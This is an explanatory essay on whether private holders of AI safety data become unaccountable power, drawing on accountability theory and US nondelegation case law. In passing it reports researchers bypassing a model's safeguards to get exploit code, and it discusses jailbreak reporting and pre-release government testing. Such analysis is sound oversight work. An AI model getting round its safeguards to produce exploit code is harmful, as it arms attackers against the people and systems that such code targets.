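# Whether Non-State Custodians of AI Safety Data Become Unaccountable Centers of Power

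## Who holds AI safety data, and what critics fear

AI safety data is non-public information about an AI system's dangerous capabilities, flaws, safeguards or incidents. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, produce much of it when they test their own systems. Some of it reaches private bodies outside those companies, such as industry associations and nonprofit testing groups. A non-state custodian is a private, nonprofit or industry body that holds safety information that is neither public nor held by a government. Proposals made in 2026 would give some custodians public powers, including the power to write binding rules for developers. Critics say this would move power from one unelected group to another that voters could not hold accountable.

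Critics worry about accountability, a relationship in which a body must explain its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Suppose a nonprofit testing an unreleased model finds that the model can break into a power grid's control systems. The developer will presumably hear of it, but whom else must the nonprofit tell?

In the United States, a nonprofit that tests AI models may not have to report what it finds to anyone. The law professor Gadinis (2026) notes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that California requires the largest developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. That duty falls on the developer, and a capability that turns up in a test may not count as an incident. Companies and the public can report potential critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom,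 2025), so the nonprofit could choose to report there. The federal arrangement for showing models to the government before release is voluntary and covers only developers.

Afterwards, few people could ask the nonprofit what it did with the finding. Its board and funders could, but a citizen could not use the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which covers federal agencies. The developer being tested can punish the nonprofit most severely, by refusing to let its testers in next time. The nonprofit is in a position of access dependence, meaning that it can work only as long as the companies it evaluates choose to admit it.

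### Four kinds of custodian

Custodians differ considerably in who founded them and what information they receive. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, agreed in March 2025 to share information about flaws in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Gadinis reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had access to unreleased models at four companies at once for a month in the spring of 2026.

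State-recognized auditors are newer. CIO Dive reported that California's governor signed two bills in September 2026, one on how outside organizations may verify that AI systems comply with state law and another that creates a registry of AI auditors. A California State Assembly committee analysis, written before final passage, described procedures for suspending auditors or removing them from the registry, which would give a public body some control over these custodians.

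A self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI is still a proposal, but it would go furthest. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, defines an SRO as a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under a government agency. The agency approves the SRO's rules and can overrule or discipline it. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American broker-dealers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

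| Kind of custodian | Example | Data it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Industry forum | Frontier Model Forum | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities that member firms disclose to one another |
| Nonprofit evaluator | METR | Results of tests on models, some of them unreleased |
| State-recognized auditor | Auditors on California's registry | Findings on whether a system complies with state law |
| Self-regulatory organization | FINRA in finance; proposals only in AI | Examination records on member firms; for AI, these would run from training data to monitoring after release |

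### The federal government as custodian, June to November 2026

The obvious alternative is to give the data to the government, which the United States began to try in 2026. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer such a model for government testing for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government would help choose. One clause disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models.

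Ten days later a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The company had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, the first for general use and the second, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Their report came to the government's attention. On June 12 an export-control directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter contained no specifics about the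 security concern, and the evidence the company had received by then was verbal.

The two sides disagree about how serious the finding was. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's response to the problem and said the dealings had created a lack of trust. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit. Outsiders cannot tell whether the government overreacted, because they have mainly Anthropic's description of the evidence, and the company was then preparing to sell shares to the public.

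The government ended the controls much as it had imposed them, out of public view. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on June 26. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Thomas attributes the outcome to "informal negotiations". Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its models, quick notice of significant jailbreaks (techniques that bypass a model's safeguards) and computing power for government research. At the government's request, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26. News that the administration had cleared a broad launch came on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

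People elsewhere on the political spectrum share the view in that liberal think tank's title. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already argued in June that the voluntary program was really involuntary preapproval. That label seems fair for those weeks, since two leading developers held back or withdrew a product on the government's word. It is harder to judge whether the label describes a lasting system, because the rules are secret.

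Officials finished the testing framework around August 1 and went over it with selected companies days later, but would not publish it, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). They had classified the benchmarks and the threshold for coverage but not the framework itself, yet an official told reporters that this did not oblige them to "broadcast" it, The Next Web reported. Even the companies consulted were working largely from memory, sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), and the framework had no process for them to report publicly on incidents that their models cause before release. The government's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had published some of its findings until officials told it in June to pause, Gizmodo wrote, citing The Wall Street Journal. In October, *The Many Open Questions*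 (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and who may read it.

A nonprofit called Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to obtain the Trump administration's AI testing framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the program, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The administration reached an agreement with the group that month and then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's November article *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld all 30 records that officials had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Among them was a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered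 Models". The administration withheld it partly under the FOIA exemption for classified information, even though an official had said in August that the framework was unclassified.

Still, the suit forced the agencies to file an index describing each withheld record and the legal ground for keeping it secret, and a judge can test those grounds. If the Frontier Model Forum or METR had held the same seven pages, Protect Democracy would have had no FOIA claim.

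### Why some people want custodians outside government

Critics also fear political misuse, and events in 2026 made that fear more vivid. Earlier that year, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Anthropic's models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, so the company was already in a dispute with the administration when the June directive came. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democratic National Committee, or that holds back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The Center allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that secrecy can make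 either an approval or a refusal look like cronyism.

On this view, moving the data to a different agency would not help much, because the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss the heads of nearly all federal agencies at will. Thomas therefore looks for independence in the SRO's private board, whose members the president could not remove. But the fear of misuse also supports remedies that would restrain a government custodian without replacing it. The Center for American Progress asks Congress for mandatory disclosure, judicial review and a possible congressional override, and Anthropic asked for a transparent process in statute.

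Firms have reasons to keep the data from governments. A developer that tells a regulator about a near miss may be handing over evidence against itself, and California's law carries a civil penalty that the state attorney general enforces. After June, a developer could also reason that one report of a narrow jailbreak had made Anthropic lose its two best models for more than two weeks. The Forum's slides for a federal workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define "information sharing" as a continuing exchange among companies, researchers, governments and civil society, and "incident reporting" as a formal notice to a government body.

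Leaks are another concern, because a precise account of a working jailbreak also shows readers how to use it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* mentions material "too sensitive to release publicly". That is a good argument for confidentiality, but a government office can keep secrets too. Fear of penalties is not a decisive argument for private custody either. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and compares reporting systems run by regulators with those run by government agencies that do not regulate. An agency of the second kind could collect reports without having to impose penalties itself.

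Staffing is also a real difficulty for government regulators. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn, and notes that the SEC lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to test models for cyber or biological threats. But governments have done this work. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch and found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior, and CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards on Fable 5. Thomas himself concedes that Congress could in theory give a regulator every advantage he claims for an SRO, though he doubts that it would.

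### The objection in plain premises

Critics of non-state custody need not deny any of this. Their argument can be put in five steps:

1. A body that holds AI safety data controls what officials, customers and the public learn about a model, and when.
2. This control is power, because other people's decisions to release, buy or ban the model depend on it.
3. Power over the public is legitimate only if the public, or officials it elects, can question the holder, judge it and impose consequences.
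4. Voters did not choose the custodian's board, cannot remove it and have no right to see its files.
5. Therefore, giving the data to a non-state custodian moves power from one unelected place to another without making it accountable.

A defender can reply that information may confer no power if nobody acts on it, and that a custodian controls little if other testers can reproduce its findings. Legitimacy, meaning that people have reason to accept a body's decisions, may come from fair procedures or good results as well as from control by voters. The claim about voters is also weaker where a state can strike an auditor off a register or an agency can overrule an SRO.

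The argument also does not show that a government custodian would do better, so critics who want one need to show that separately. The federal record of 2026 only partly supports their claim. Voters can remove a president, senators wrote to the administration for answers, and Protect Democracy could go to court, but none of this had made the framework public by November.

### Four outcomes to tell apart

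"Unaccountable power" covers several different failures, and evidence for one can be evidence against another.

A custodian *dominates* when it can use what it knows to steer developers, officials or the public, and they have no effective way to challenge it. For example, an evaluator would dominate if its private verdicts decided which models reached the market and no one could appeal them.

*Capture* occurs when an overseer serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. A captured forum might not disclose an embarrassing flaw because its members prefer silence. The firms then hold the power, and the custodian shields them from scrutiny.

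A custodian is *absorbed* when it stays legally private but does what the state wants. Officials then get the data and the influence without the duties public law would place on them. Anthropic is a developer, not a custodian, but the promises it made as the June controls ended suggest how fast a private body under pressure can move toward the government.

Another fear is that the custodian is too weak to matter. It holds files, perhaps alarming ones, but nobody has to act on them. Dependence on access adds to this weakness, because a tester that presses too hard may lose its access.

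A remedy for one of these problems can worsen another. Giving an evaluator a legal right of entry would cure weakness but raise the risk of domination. Closer government supervision guards against capture by industry but makes absorption easier. It can also be hard for outsiders to tell which condition a body is in. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the Forum's sharing agreement but notes that details of its implementation and use are "unclear". A reader of that page would struggle to distinguish a forum that had fixed a dozen dangerous flaws from one that had concealed them or had never received any.

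## Political theory on when holding information becomes power

The critics claim that control over AI safety data is a form of power, and that such power is legitimate only if the public can call its holder to account. How well these claims fit a custodian depends on who else has the data and who can demand an explanation.

### An actor and a forum

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organization whose conduct is at issue, and the forum is whoever can demand an account of it, such as a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office, or even a journalist. The actor reports what it did and, especially after a failure, justifies it. The forum can then dispute that account and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

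Bovens requires that the actor feel obliged to answer, even if the duty is informal or, as with a voluntary audit, self-imposed. The consequences need only be possible, and they range from a fine to a ruined public career. Someone other than the forum can impose them. Many national audit offices, for example, can expose waste but must leave it to parliament to act.

Publishing documents does not satisfy this definition of accountability, because no particular person or body has to examine them and demand answers. A custodian that posts an annual summary of its work is transparent to that extent, but it becomes accountable when another body can ask what the summary left out and impose consequences if the answer is inadequate.

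By this definition, the nonprofit that finds a model able to break into a power grid's control systems is accountable to several parties. Its board, its funders and the developer are each a forum, or close to one, but the people who get their electricity from the grid are not.

### Seven ways to call a custodian to account

People can disagree about whether a private custodian is accountable at all because there is more than one model of accountability. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, describe two. Under the delegation model, a body answers to whoever entrusted it with power. Under the participation model, it answers to the people its decisions affect. Elections satisfy both models because voters grant power to a government and also live under it. But developers give a private custodian its data, while its decisions about that data affect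 everyone else. A custodian could therefore satisfy the delegation model by keeping every promise it made to developers, even if it had no obligations to the public.

Grant and Keohane identify seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics. *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* (2003), an earlier paper by Keohane, listed eight, including elections. Grant and Keohane leave elections out because no global electorate exists. Private custodians have no electorate either, so the list of seven suits them well.

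| Mechanism | Who applies it | Can it reach a private custodian? |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors inside the organization | Yes, but only from within: the board can dismiss the director |
| Supervisory | Another organization with authority over it | Only if a law creates a supervisor, such as an agency above an SRO |
| Fiscal | Funders | Yes: donors can stop giving, and so can developers that pay fees or dues |
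| Legal | Courts | In part: a court needs some legal duty that the custodian has broken |
| Market | Investors and customers | Weakly, and only if users of its findings have somewhere else to go |
| Peer | Similar organizations | Weakly, as long as peers cannot see the files |
| Public reputational | The public and peers | Weakly, unless somebody leaks |

Secrecy accounts for most of the weak entries. Grant and Keohane find that market, peer and reputational accountability are the main restraints on nongovernmental organizations (NGOs), and they point out that all three require widely available information. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to dispose of the Brent Spar, an oil installation, in the North Sea, and alleged that it held 5,000 tons of oil. Greenpeace later admitted that it had greatly overestimated the amount, and an independent marine certification body broadly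 confirmed Shell's much lower figure. Outsiders could check how much oil there was, but if a custodian exaggerated or played down a confidential finding about an AI model, they could not check it without similar access to the model.

The other four mechanisms can work without public disclosure, because only the forum has to see the files. But without a supervising agency, they leave a private custodian answering mainly to its board, its donors and the developers it contracts with.

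Grant and Keohane worry less about this when an NGO is weak than when it is so credible that false claims no longer hurt it. They also cite a 2003 One World Trust assessment of seven NGOs, six firms and five multilateral organizations, which found no significant difference in overall accountability among the three types. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to assume that an organization's legal form determines how accountable it is.

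### Authorization, procedure and results

Legitimacy is a separate question from accountability. Black (2008) observes in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* that practicing Catholics regard the pope as legitimate although he does not answer to them. In the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's terms, roughly, input legitimacy comes from authorization and output legitimacy comes from results. Vivien Schmidt later added "throughput" legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the procedures in between.

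An industry forum has its members' authorization but not the public's. It could gain some procedural legitimacy by hearing developers before ruling against them, or by excluding staff with a financial stake in the outcome. Good results are harder to show, because a custodian's successes are flaws that firms fixed before anyone exploited them, and these are often as confidential as its failures.

Black writes about regulators outside the state, such as the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for timber. They often cannot rely on the law, so they need other people's acceptance more than a government agency does. That acceptance can be limited to a particular role. Black cites an argument that ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, is legitimate as a technical coordinator but not as a maker of broader policy, because it makes decisions in private and few people can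 take part. Similarly, developers and officials might trust an AI evaluator to measure how well a model can hack without accepting that it should decide whether the model goes on sale.

Black also doubts that one kind of accountability can replace another. An audit may reassure people who care about competence and honest bookkeeping, but it will not satisfy those who object that nobody elected the custodian. Defenders who point to fair procedures or good results are disputing the critics' standard of control by voters, and the custodian's record alone cannot settle that dispute.

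### The custodian as go-between

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) offers a starting point for explaining how a body that only collects and passes on information could come to have power. It adds an intermediary to the usual picture of a regulator and a firm. The regulator works through this intermediary to change the behavior of a target. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has too few inspectors to monitor all food imports, so it enlists independent bodies to accredit private auditors. Regulators also use intermediaries for their expertise, their access to firms, and the credibility that comes with independence.

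Abbott and his coauthors use "capture" more broadly than usual, for any case in which one of the three parties comes to dominate another. A target can dominate the intermediary, most easily when it pays for the audit and can choose a different auditor. A regulator can also dominate the intermediary, perhaps to appear active, in which case the custodian is absorbed. An intermediary can come to lead the regulator, because it knows from experience which rules work and can press for rules that increase demand for its own services. But an independent intermediary that watches both the regulator and the firms makes it harder for the firms to dominate the regulator.

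Existing AI custodians fit the model imperfectly because they often work without a regulator. A developer may choose its own evaluator, and the members of an industry forum are themselves the targets. *Enriching the RIT Framework* (2017), a companion article by the same three scholars, stresses how much it matters who selects an intermediary. When developers do the selecting, capture by industry seems a more immediate danger than a custodian that dominates them.

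That could change with time. Kruck (2017), in *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries*, examines credit rating agencies, private firms that grade the risk that borrowers will default. Financial regulators had built those grades into their rules. After the global financial crisis, American regulators tried to remove them and largely failed. They could in principle take back the authority they had given, but they had long neglected to develop the skills to replace the agencies, and both they and investors had come to see relying on ratings as normal. Kruck expects such shifts of power to be largest when the intermediary starts out with its own resources and regulators transfer a lot of authority to it and rely on it for a long time. Stricter oversight may even have strengthened the agencies by confirming that they had a proper place in the system.

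### Four conditions for power

Kruck gauges a regulator's dependence by asking how essential the intermediary's resources are and how easily the regulator could replace them. Extending this to confidential information gives four conditions under which custody turns into power:

1. Nobody else has the information. If other testers can reproduce a finding, a custodian gains little by burying or exaggerating it.
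2. Others must rely on the custodian's word. Officials who can inspect the evidence themselves, or who have other grounds for a decision, need not defer to it.
3. The custodian has discretion over what to pass on. A body that must forward every serious finding by a fixed deadline has nothing to bargain with.
4. Neither side can leave. If developers can stop supplying data, or the people who use the findings can turn to another source, the custodian has to keep them content.

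All four are matters of degree. An evaluator that depends on developers for access clearly falls short on the last, since they can shut it out. Discretion is the hardest to remove by rule, because somebody has to judge whether a description of a jailbreak is too dangerous to circulate. Grant and Keohane similarly distinguish agents who carry out instructions from trustees who must decide for themselves what their office requires.

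### A worked example

Suppose a custodian holds one serious finding on each of four developers. It can publish a finding, warn the developer privately or stay silent. The figures here are invented. Publication costs a developer $10 million, including lost sales and the repair. A private warning costs it $2 million, for the repair alone. Silence costs the developer nothing but leaves the public with an expected loss of $30 million from the unrepaired flaw.

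A developer would therefore give up as much as 8 to receive a private warning instead of seeing the finding in the news. That gap is the custodian's leverage, and it totals 32 across four developers. The custodian might want deeper access or a later release date instead of money, and it may not have to ask, since developers who know about the gap will try to please it. Silence would be worth more to a developer, up to 10. The public, which takes no part in the bargaining, would bear the loss of 30.

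Suppose a rival body holds the same findings and publishes each one with a probability of one half, whatever the custodian does. When the custodian warns a developer privately, the finding still comes out half the time, so the developer's average loss is half of 10 plus half of 2, or 6. The gap between publication and a private warning shrinks from 8 to 4, and it disappears if the rival always publishes.

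A rival holder that publishes only when it has something to gain is less helpful, because the developer then has to placate two bodies that can each expose it. A second holder can contradict a false claim and make a true finding harder to suppress, but it does not take away anyone's power to reveal such a finding.

Suppose next that the custodian has no rival, but a developer can decline testing at a cost of 3, perhaps because customers like to see an outside evaluation. The developer will reject any arrangement it expects to cost more than 3. A private warning already costs 2, so the custodian can demand at most 1 more. The developer has to decide before the tests, though, because the testers will still know what they found if it withdraws afterward.

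| Situation | Leverage over one developer | Leverage over all four |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian, no way out | 8 | 32 |
| A rival publishes half the time | 4 | 16 |
| A rival always publishes | 0 | 0 |
| One custodian, but a developer can decline testing at a cost of 3 | 1 | 4 |

The option to withdraw can even give developers leverage over the custodian. Suppose the custodian values publishing a finding at 12, because of the good it would do, a private warning at 4, and the future cooperation of each of four developers at 5. If only the exposed developer would leave, publishing is worth 12 minus 5, or 7, so the custodian publishes. If all four would leave in protest, publishing is worth 12 minus 20, or −8, so the custodian gives only a private warning, and the developers, by acting together, have kept the finding from the public without conceding anything.

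A real custodian might publish on principle, and a real developer could not be sure its competitors would join a boycott. The example shows only the direction of each change's effect.

### Is the power merely relocated?

Critics who say that private custody merely relocates power can use this example. They could even argue that custody creates power, because nobody had leverage over all four developers while each held only its own finding. Pooling the findings created that leverage and gave it to people whom no voter had chosen. On the delegation model, those people answer to the developers that supplied the data, if they answer to anyone. Kruck's account of the rating agencies suggests that officials who come to depend on the custodian will find it hard to end that dependence.

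This argument wrongly treats information like money. A developer that shares a finding still knows it and loses only the ability to keep it secret. Each new holder makes concealment harder, so total unaccountable power can fall even as more unelected people know the finding.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues for dividing information in this way. It warns that a few executives or officials could use exclusive access to AI that surpasses top human experts to seize control of a country. Ideally, the public would know what the models can do and who uses them for what. Where national security or the danger of misuse rules this out, the paper recommends sharing the information among several groups: a significant number of the developer's employees, officials in the executive, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes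 and independent auditors. Anyone planning a coup would then have to deceive or win over people in all of these groups. Auditors can also support democratic oversight by verifying a developer's statements for officials who lack the technical knowledge to do so.

This is an argument for having several custodians, some public and some private, rather than a single one, even the government. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from a career-advice organization, likewise favors sharing the most dangerous capabilities with Congress and auditors. It also warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make a power grab by a company harder but one by government officials easier. Both works reason about incentives in a situation that has not yet arisen, so they offer reasons to divide information but no evidence of how well that works in practice.

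Critics can fairly reply that having several unaccountable holders does not create accountability. Grant and Keohane distinguish checks and balances, which restrain an actor beforehand by requiring other people's cooperation, from accountability, which exposes and punishes conduct afterward. Five bodies with copies of the same file may prevent one another from hiding it even though citizens have no right to question any of them. Bovens separates a constitutional test, whether an arrangement curbs abuses of power, from a democratic one, whether it lets elected bodies monitor conduct and change it. He suggests that the European Union's independent agencies do better on the constitutional test, because courts, an ombudsman and an anti-fraud office watch them, while their link to elected bodies remains very indirect.

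Dividing the data can also make blame harder to assign. If five bodies knew about the threat to the power grid and each assumed that another had warned the operator, it would be unclear which of them should answer for the blackout. Bovens describes this problem of many hands within a single organization, and Black also finds it among networks of regulators. One can hold either a lead body or every body responsible for everything, or hold each responsible for its own part, in which case a failure that falls between the parts may be nobody's fault.

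The holders must also differ from one another if they are to restrain one another. Grant and Keohane think collusion is more likely than restraint in informal networks of officials from several governments when the members lack diversity. AI custodians that share donors, hire from the same laboratories and need access to the same four developers might all stay silent for the same reason. In the worked example, such custodians would be rivals with a close to zero chance of publishing.

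Spreading information among holders with different interests reduces what any one of them can do with it, and a weaker holder needs less supervision. Critics therefore go too far when they say that this merely relocates power, but they are right that it does not make the arrangement democratic. That would require at least one elected body to be able to question the holders and act on their answers.

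### Does an agency's knowledge reach elected officials?

A government agency does not automatically satisfy this requirement. In a parliamentary democracy, Bovens explains, voters delegate authority to representatives, who delegate it to ministers, who delegate it to civil servants, and each group answers to the one before it. This works only if each group tells the one it answers to what that group needs to know. American agencies answer to the president, while Congress has to get its information from a separate branch. An agency could receive every dangerous finding in the industry and still leave legislators as uninformed as the public has been about the administration's 2026 testing framework. Voters could not weigh those findings either if they never heard of them.

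Forethought lists legislators separately from executive officials as recipients and calls for including people from all major parties. It also urges governments to build technical skill in both branches. Giving the data to an executive agency would meet only part of that standard. Even a regulator designed to be independent of politicians is difficult to hold accountable. Black's *Calling Regulators to Account* attributes part of this difficulty to the tension between independence and political control, which leaves it unclear who is responsible for what.

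Bovens describes an indirect kind of accountability in which ombudsmen and audit offices usually have few powers to enforce their conclusions, but most have influence because they ultimately report to a minister or to parliament. Such an office could read confidential AI findings without publishing them and tell a legislative committee whether the custodian had handled them properly. The right statute could let it inspect a private custodian as readily as an agency.

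Congress has stronger tools against an agency than against a private nonprofit because it controls the agency's budget. It can subpoena documents from either, but its members must first know there is something to ask for. A legal duty to report serious findings to a bipartisan committee would remove that obstacle for both public and private custodians.

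## What courts require of private bodies that use public power

Congress has not given any private custodian power over AI developers. If it did, developers could challenge the arrangement under the private nondelegation doctrine, the US constitutional rule that private bodies may not exercise government power unless public officials keep control of it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the rule to two sources. The first is the Constitution's division of federal power among Congress, the president and the courts, none of which may simply hand its power to someone else. The second is the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take anyone's liberty or property without due process of law. Rules written by a business's competitors could threaten both.

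### From coal prices to telephone subsidies

In the 1930s a federal law made smaller coal producers follow the minimum wages and maximum hours that the largest producers had negotiated with mine workers. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), calling it delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private persons whose interests might conflict with those of other firms in the business. A forum in which the four largest AI developers wrote binding rules for every start-up would closely resemble this arrangement.

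Under an amended version of the law, regional boards of producers proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). The producers on the boards still had a stake in the price, but officials now made the final decision.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court considered a fund that telephone carriers must pay into to subsidize service for people who would otherwise lack it. A private nonprofit company estimates the fund's expenses and projects the carriers' revenues, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses those figures to set the carriers' payments. The Court found the company subordinate to the FCC, which appoints its board, approves its budget and may revise its projections. The challengers complained that the FCC merely rubber-stamped the company's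 work, but the Court found it sufficient that the figures could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

That answer makes the doctrine a weak guarantee of accountability. An official could satisfy the Court by signing all of the private body's recommendations unread. Suppose an agency had to approve each new AI model but could not repeat the tests a nonprofit had run on it. The nonprofit's verdict would then decide most cases, even though the legal authority to decide would belong to the agency.

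### Horseracing and the power to investigate

A dispute over horseracing regulation may settle how much enforcement power a private body can have. In 2020 Congress recognized a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Congress copied much of this design from securities regulation.

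The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the Authority's rulemaking power in 2022. At that time the FTC could check only whether a proposed rule was consistent with the statute and with rules already approved. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's policy. Congress then amended the law to let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have both since upheld the rulemaking provisions.

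The two courts disagree about enforcement. On June 11, 2026, the Fifth Circuit declared the enforcement provisions unconstitutional. Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen’s Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, pointed out that the Authority could investigate, search, charge and fine people before the FTC had any say. The Authority's investigators had searched one veterinarian's trailer and found two buckets he had forgotten to clear out, containing a substance banned two weeks earlier. The Authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. An administrative law judge affirmed the decision, and the FTC declined to review it. Duncan wrote that by the time an agency can step in, it is too late. Many people will also settle before then, as a trainer facing a $55,000 fine did.

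The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same provisions in December 2025. It stressed that the FTC can review any sanction afresh and can write rules that restrict the Authority's investigations. The federal government also defends the provisions. In *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) argue that if the Authority penalizes a jockey for using the whip too often, the FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself, so the Authority has in effect only made a recommendation. They add that the Authority has never issued a subpoena or sought an injunction, and that since December 2025 an FTC rule has required it to get approval before doing either. Duncan answers that Congress gave the Authority these powers by statute, and that an agency cannot rewrite a statute with a rule.

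The Supreme Court has not resolved the conflict. It blocked the Fifth Circuit's earlier ruling in October 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority v. National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association* (2024), and later sent the horseracing cases back for reconsideration in light of *Consumers' Research*. In August 2026 the government and the Authority asked the justices to review the Fifth Circuit's new decision, and their petitions were still pending on September 8.

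For AI, the better rule may depend on the power being used. An agency could rerun a custodian's hacking test on the same model, much as the FTC can watch the race again. But if a custodian searched a developer's servers without good cause, a later review could not undo what its staff had learned. Prior approval therefore makes more sense for the power to compel information than for the power to grade a test, and Congress could avoid Duncan's objection by requiring that approval in the statute.

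### Expulsion from an industry

*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* involves the organization that advocates of an AI self-regulator most often use as their model. AltsWire's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Alpine’s Challenge to FINRA’s Authority* reports that a FINRA hearing panel found that Alpine, a brokerage firm, had charged unreasonable fees and moved customers' securities into its own accounts as if abandoned. FINRA then sought to expel the firm in an expedited proceeding.

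Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA was unlawful because it was either a private body with too much unsupervised power or a part of the government whose officials had not been appointed as the Constitution requires.

In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the merits or the time for seeking review had run out, according to Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling*. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment notes that expulsion, unlike other sanctions, forces a firm to close its securities business, which a later victory at the SEC cannot undo. The court was ruling on a preliminary injunction, so it decided only that Alpine would probably win this part of its case. It did not decide whether FINRA's officials need government appointments.

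Judge Justin Walker would have gone further, objecting in a partial dissent that the SEC does not control FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or first-round decisions. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* quotes his dissent. The law firm concludes that the ruling leaves FINRA's business almost unchanged, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

Duncan distinguished FINRA from the horseracing body but expressly declined to say whether FINRA itself is constitutional. The SEC can investigate and sue brokers itself, take away FINRA's power to enforce its rules, and remove FINRA's directors for cause. The FTC has none of these powers over horseracing. Thomas would give an AI supervisor similar powers to act alongside the SRO, partly because he thinks leaving enforcement solely to a private body would raise constitutional problems.

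If developers had to belong to an AI SRO to release a frontier model, expelling a developer could shut down its main business. Under the reasoning in *Alpine*, a government agency would have to review the expulsion before it took effect.

### Where independence can come from after *Trump v. Slaughter*

When an agency makes the final decision, the public has some control over the private body, but so does whoever controls the agency. Since June 2026, that has usually been the president.

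On June 29 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that President Trump could dismiss Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, even though the law allowed removal only for causes such as neglect of duty. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who uses that power at will. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect FTC commissioners from dismissal. The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. On the same day the Court upheld protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition".

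Chief Justice John Roberts defended the result by arguing that such officials can "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people" only if presidents can dismiss them, as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. This is the chain of delegation that Bovens describes, with the voters at one end. The three dissenters objected that the Constitution has no provision on removal and that the Court had unsettled more than a century of practice.

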